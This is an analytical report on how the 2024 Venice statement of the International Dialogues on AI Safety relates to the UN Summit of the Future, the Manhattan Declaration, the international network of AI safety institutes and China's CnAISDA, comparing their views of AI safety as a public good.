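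In the same interview Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that week his government further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two countries have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to slow down, so Sheehan's original doubt has held up well. Thorbecke had doubted that cooperation would come "anytime soon", and about two years passed before official talks on AI risks.

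None of these accounts credits IDAIS with a part in the government talks. Werbach comes closest, naming its dialogues as one of several points of contact between the two countries, but he attributes no official decision to them. IDAIS was also one of several such dialogues. Thorbecke counted a dozen unofficial or semi-official discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who had spent seven years in a separate dialogue on AI and national security.

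IDAIS may have had influence without being credited for it. Guest and colleagues expected such meetings to work mostly through private conversations between participants and their own institutions, which would leave little for journalists to find. The most visible personal link is Fu Ying, the former Chinese diplomat who took part in the Venice meeting. In February 2026, three months before the two governments agreed to resume talks, she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, though she may well have done so even without IDAIS.

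## How was it read beside the UN Summit of the Future and the network of AI safety institutes?

The Venice statement came out when the United Nations was about to publish its own plan for governing AI and hold a summit, and the United States was preparing the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes. The main reports on the statement treated it as a separate story from these events. Researchers in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere published the fullest comparison in 2025.

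### The events of that autumn

- **16 September 2024.** IDAIS released the Venice statement.
- **18 September.** The American government announced that the institutes would meet in San Francisco in November. The notice, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), came from the standards agency that housed the American institute.
- **19 September.** The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries, published its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The date comes from the press notice, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals for Global* (2024).
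- **22 September.** World leaders at the UN Summit of the Future adopted the Pact for the Future and its annexes, which include the Global Digital Compact, according to the United Nations' *Pact of the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024).
- **22 September.** Bengio and 20 other researchers and policy experts signed the Manhattan Declaration after a meeting at UN headquarters. Mila (2024), the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, gives this date, but AI Safety in China gives 26 September.
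- **20 to 21 November.** Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco.

The American announcement came two days after the Venice statement but was not a response to it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had already announced the network in Seoul in May.

### Who connected them

Neither Tobin's article in the *New York Times* nor Gardels's in *Noema* mentions the summit or the network. *AI Safety in China* covered the summit, the Venice statement and the Manhattan Declaration in a single issue, but as separate items. The issue begins with the summit, where China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced a plan to help poorer countries develop and use AI. The Venice statement comes much later, under expert opinion, and is not among the issue's key takeaways.

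Journalists could more easily connect the Manhattan Declaration with the UN than they could the Venice statement. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* pointed out that some of the declaration's signatories also sat on the UN advisory body, including its co-chair, James Manyika of Google. *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* cites the UN report but not the Venice statement. At least three people signed both documents: Bengio, Cuéllar and Zeng Yi, who was also on the UN advisory body.

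One of the declaration's ten points is headed "Fostering AI as a global public good". Within days, Bengio had signed both the declaration and the Venice statement, which called AI *safety* a public good. The two views are compatible, and the declaration also calls for more research on safety.

### What each text treats as the public good

Blomquist and colleagues compared the Venice statement with the Manhattan Declaration, the UN report and a Chinese report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, which came out at a conference in Shanghai two months before the Venice meeting. They concluded that the four use the same phrase for different things:

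| Text | What it treats as the public good | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Venice statement | Safety measures and ways to verify them | Preventing catastrophes from advanced AI |
| Manhattan Declaration | Scientific knowledge about AI | Including researchers from every region |
| Shanghai report | Knowing how to govern AI, and being able to | Governance in general, including reliability and fairness |
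| UN report | Several things, including knowledge, standards and skills | Development, especially in poorer countries |

This simplifies the texts. The Manhattan Declaration uses the phrase for AI, as its heading shows, but the passage that Blomquist and colleagues quote from the UN report uses it for pooled scientific knowledge. Blomquist and colleagues were describing each document's general message more than its wording.

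The differences still affect who would get the money. The Venice signatories wanted global funds for research on safety and verification. The UN advisory body also recommended a global fund, but mainly to help countries that cannot afford the computing power, data and training they need to use AI. That fund would cover shared computers and collections of data, as well as tools for testing models. A government could pay generously into it and still do very little for the research the Venice scientists wanted.

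Blomquist and colleagues also explain that countries can provide public goods in different ways. Protection against disease depends heavily on the least careful country, because an outbreak there can spread everywhere, and unsafe AI development may be similar. A scientific breakthrough, such as a method for proving that a system is safe, has to be made only once before everyone can use it. Other goods need contributions from many countries, as when countries agreed to stop using the gases that damage the ozone layer.

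The Venice proposals differ in how many countries they need. The research funds could succeed even if only a few countries paid, since one good method might be enough. But a minimum set of precautions protects people only if every country with a leading developer adopts it, so the proposed international body would need both the United States and China.

### Objections to the phrase

Blomquist and colleagues raised three main objections to the phrase, and these objections are on the whole more convincing than the answers to them.

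One objection to making AI safety something the whole world must provide is that it blurs responsibility. A few companies and states build the most advanced models, and people can reasonably expect them to make those models safe. If everyone shares that duty, the developers may find it easier to spread the blame. Companies may also spend less on safety research if they expect to have to share the results.

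The researchers answer that regulation should start with national rules. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the United States improved its own safety regime, which later contributed to international standards. They added that negotiating a treaty is a waste of time if a company can take a precaution by itself. This is sensible, and the Venice proposals already fit it fairly well because they require developers to prove their case to a national authority, so the objection applies more to the statement's title than to its contents.

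It is harder to answer the objection that some safety work, such as interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), also makes models more capable. Companies can exploit this overlap by presenting ordinary improvements as safety work, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing".

They proposed separating the work that is safe to share from the rest. They thought this would be fairly easy for incident procedures, testing protocols, auditing tools and shutdown mechanisms, but not for research on making models reliable or keeping them in line with human intentions. For the difficult cases, they suggested using trusted intermediaries or disclosing a method's principles without its sensitive details. Most of what the Venice signatories asked governments to do belongs to the easier group, but the signatories' research funds would probably also have to pay for some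 of the harder work.

The remaining objection is that poorer countries did little to create the risk but may have to follow rules that slow their development. They made the same complaint in climate negotiations and won the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Some people reply that safe AI will eventually make every country richer, but Blomquist and colleagues thought this was not enough, because countries without a say now could lose both the early benefits and their influence over later decisions.

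They recommended giving poorer countries a part in making the rules and helping them build expertise, but left the question of who should pay to future research. The Venice statement does not mention poorer countries. Its suggestion that states could make market access depend on meeting global standards might hurt these countries most, because they have the least money to spend on complying.

The researchers also listed as an open question how far describing something as a public good has ever led countries to act together. That is a large gap, because getting them to do so is the main practical reason for using the term.

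Several of the 16 authors, including Sheehan, work at organisations active in US-China dialogue, such as Concordia AI, Carnegie and Tsinghua University, and so have a professional interest in language that both sides can accept. Brian Tse had signed the Manhattan Declaration, and two others appear to have helped write the Shanghai report. These ties gave the authors reasons to play down their objections, which makes the objections more believable.

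### The network and the body proposed in Venice

Like the international body that the Venice signatories wanted, the institute network would bring government AI safety bodies together across borders. But the Venice body would also have held its members to a minimum set of precautions.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) calls itself "a forum that brings together technical expertise". Its mission statement covers research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of other countries. The members "plan" to do these things and will share results "as appropriate". The mission statement gives the network no power over governments or companies and contains nothing about registering models, reporting incidents or preparing for emergencies.

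The network's first projects also had little to do with the Beijing red lines. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up. They did not test whether the model could copy itself or help someone build a weapon.

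The exercise showed that small differences in method can change a model's test results. This matters for the Venice proposals because if friendly institutes have this problem when they work together on one model, rival states will find it much harder to check each other's claims.

The network also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as fake images used for fraud or child abuse. These harms are serious, but they are not the kind of catastrophe the Venice scientists were writing about, and the sum is tiny compared with the "significant fraction" of world AI research spending they wanted.

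China was not a member of the network. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) called it "notable by its absence", given that it had attended the first AI summit in Britain. Scientists from governments outside the network were invited to San Francisco, but Raimondo spoke of coordinating with "allies and like-minded partners". The American fact sheet for the launch also announced a task force to test AI models for national security and help maintain American leadership. The Venice signatories had asked states to keep safety work separate from competition for leadership.

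The network's mission statement says it builds on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit in May 2024, four months before the scientists met in Venice. The one personal link is Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs Singapore's institute and, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, signed the Venice statement. He may have taken its ideas to San Francisco, but the network does not credit them in any of its documents.

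The network soon lost some of its American support. ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* had noted that the launch would come about two weeks after a presidential election, and that Trump had vowed to undo Biden's main AI policy. After Trump won, his administration largely dismantled USAID, the American aid agency through which about a third of the research money was to come. In June 2025 it renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the centre kept many of the institute's functions. Britain had already renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute.

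### China's counterpart

China launched its own version of an AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 at an event beside the AI summit in Paris. In its Chinese name, "development" comes before "safety". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a study for Carnegie, used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to trace the association's origins.

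The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute took hold after Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. Several Chinese speakers welcomed it at a Beijing conference the following June. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the national institute, and some set up websites on which they claimed to represent it. In September 2024, the month of the Venice meeting, Zeng Yi showed an audience at the UN a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is very close to CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name.

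CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

Singer and colleagues identified Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi as important in building CnAISDA. All four had taken part in the Venice meeting, and Xue had also led the drafting of the Shanghai report. Fu is not listed on CnAISDA's website, but she announced the organization in Paris and in a newspaper article.

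The document that CnAISDA presented at its launch resembles the Venice statement more closely than anything from the network or the UN does. The Venice signatories wanted to "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and to set early-warning thresholds. In its English text, CnAISDA asks scientists and governments to "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that could be catastrophic. Both texts open with the argument that recent international steps show cooperation is possible "despite geopolitical tensions".

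The two documents have four people in common, so some borrowing seems likely. But red lines and thresholds were familiar terms by then, and the Chinese version of the document is vaguer, calling for early warnings about dangerous systems without mentioning thresholds. Unlike the Venice proposals, the document makes the UN the main place for governments to consult each other, calls on leading countries to help others build their AI governance, and does not require developers to prove that their models are safe.

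Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to a long process in which Chinese experts joined international discussions and then adapted what they learned to Chinese politics. That process included the summit in Britain, a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction, and the first IDAIS statement, from Oxford. In their account, IDAIS had some influence on how Chinese experts came to discuss AI safety, but they do not trace CnAISDA to the Venice meeting, which came after the campaign for a Chinese institute had begun.

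The study also found that CnAISDA paid more attention to catastrophic risks than some newer institutes did. France, a member of the network, did not mention the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control when it announced its institute in January 2025. On this point China, which was outside the network, was closer to the Venice scientists than France was.

### The UN panel and dialogue

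Three days after the Venice statement, the UN advisory body decided against recommending an international agency with powers of verification and enforcement for now. It reported that the case for one "has not been made thus far" and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Considering what the UN could achieve within a year, it proposed a small office in the UN Secretariat instead.

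The UN experts and the Venice signatories disagreed mostly about timing. The UN experts accepted that AI might require verification, enforcement and emergency responses "if or when risks become more acute", but the Venice signatories did not want states to wait. The UN experts had consulted governments and more than 2,000 people, so their report is good evidence of what states would accept in 2024, but much weaker evidence of what states would need.

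Some of the UN recommendations overlap with the Venice proposals. Governments would meet twice a year to discuss AI policy and could voluntarily report serious incidents. The new office would begin by helping them compare risk thresholds and safety frameworks. The UN could also include the 118 of its 193 members that had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. China, which belongs to the UN but not to the institute network, prefers to work through the UN, according to Singer and colleagues.

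The UN has since set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, who told member states in a briefing that they had created the world's "first standing independent scientific body on AI", according to a UN transcript. The panel could help build the scientific consensus on risks that the Venice signatories wanted. But Bengio's involvement does not show that the idea came from Venice, and the advisory body modelled its proposal for the panel on older UN scientific bodies, particularly the climate panel.

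The Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and dealt only with civilian uses of AI. *Governing AI in Geneva*, an article from the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi, reported that Secretary-General António Guterres again called there for action on autonomous weapons, which governments discuss in separate talks. The article argued that this separation is becoming hard to maintain because military and civilian AI rely on largely the same models, computers and expertise. The Venice proposals would have governments register and check a model according to what it can do, regardless of who plans to use it.
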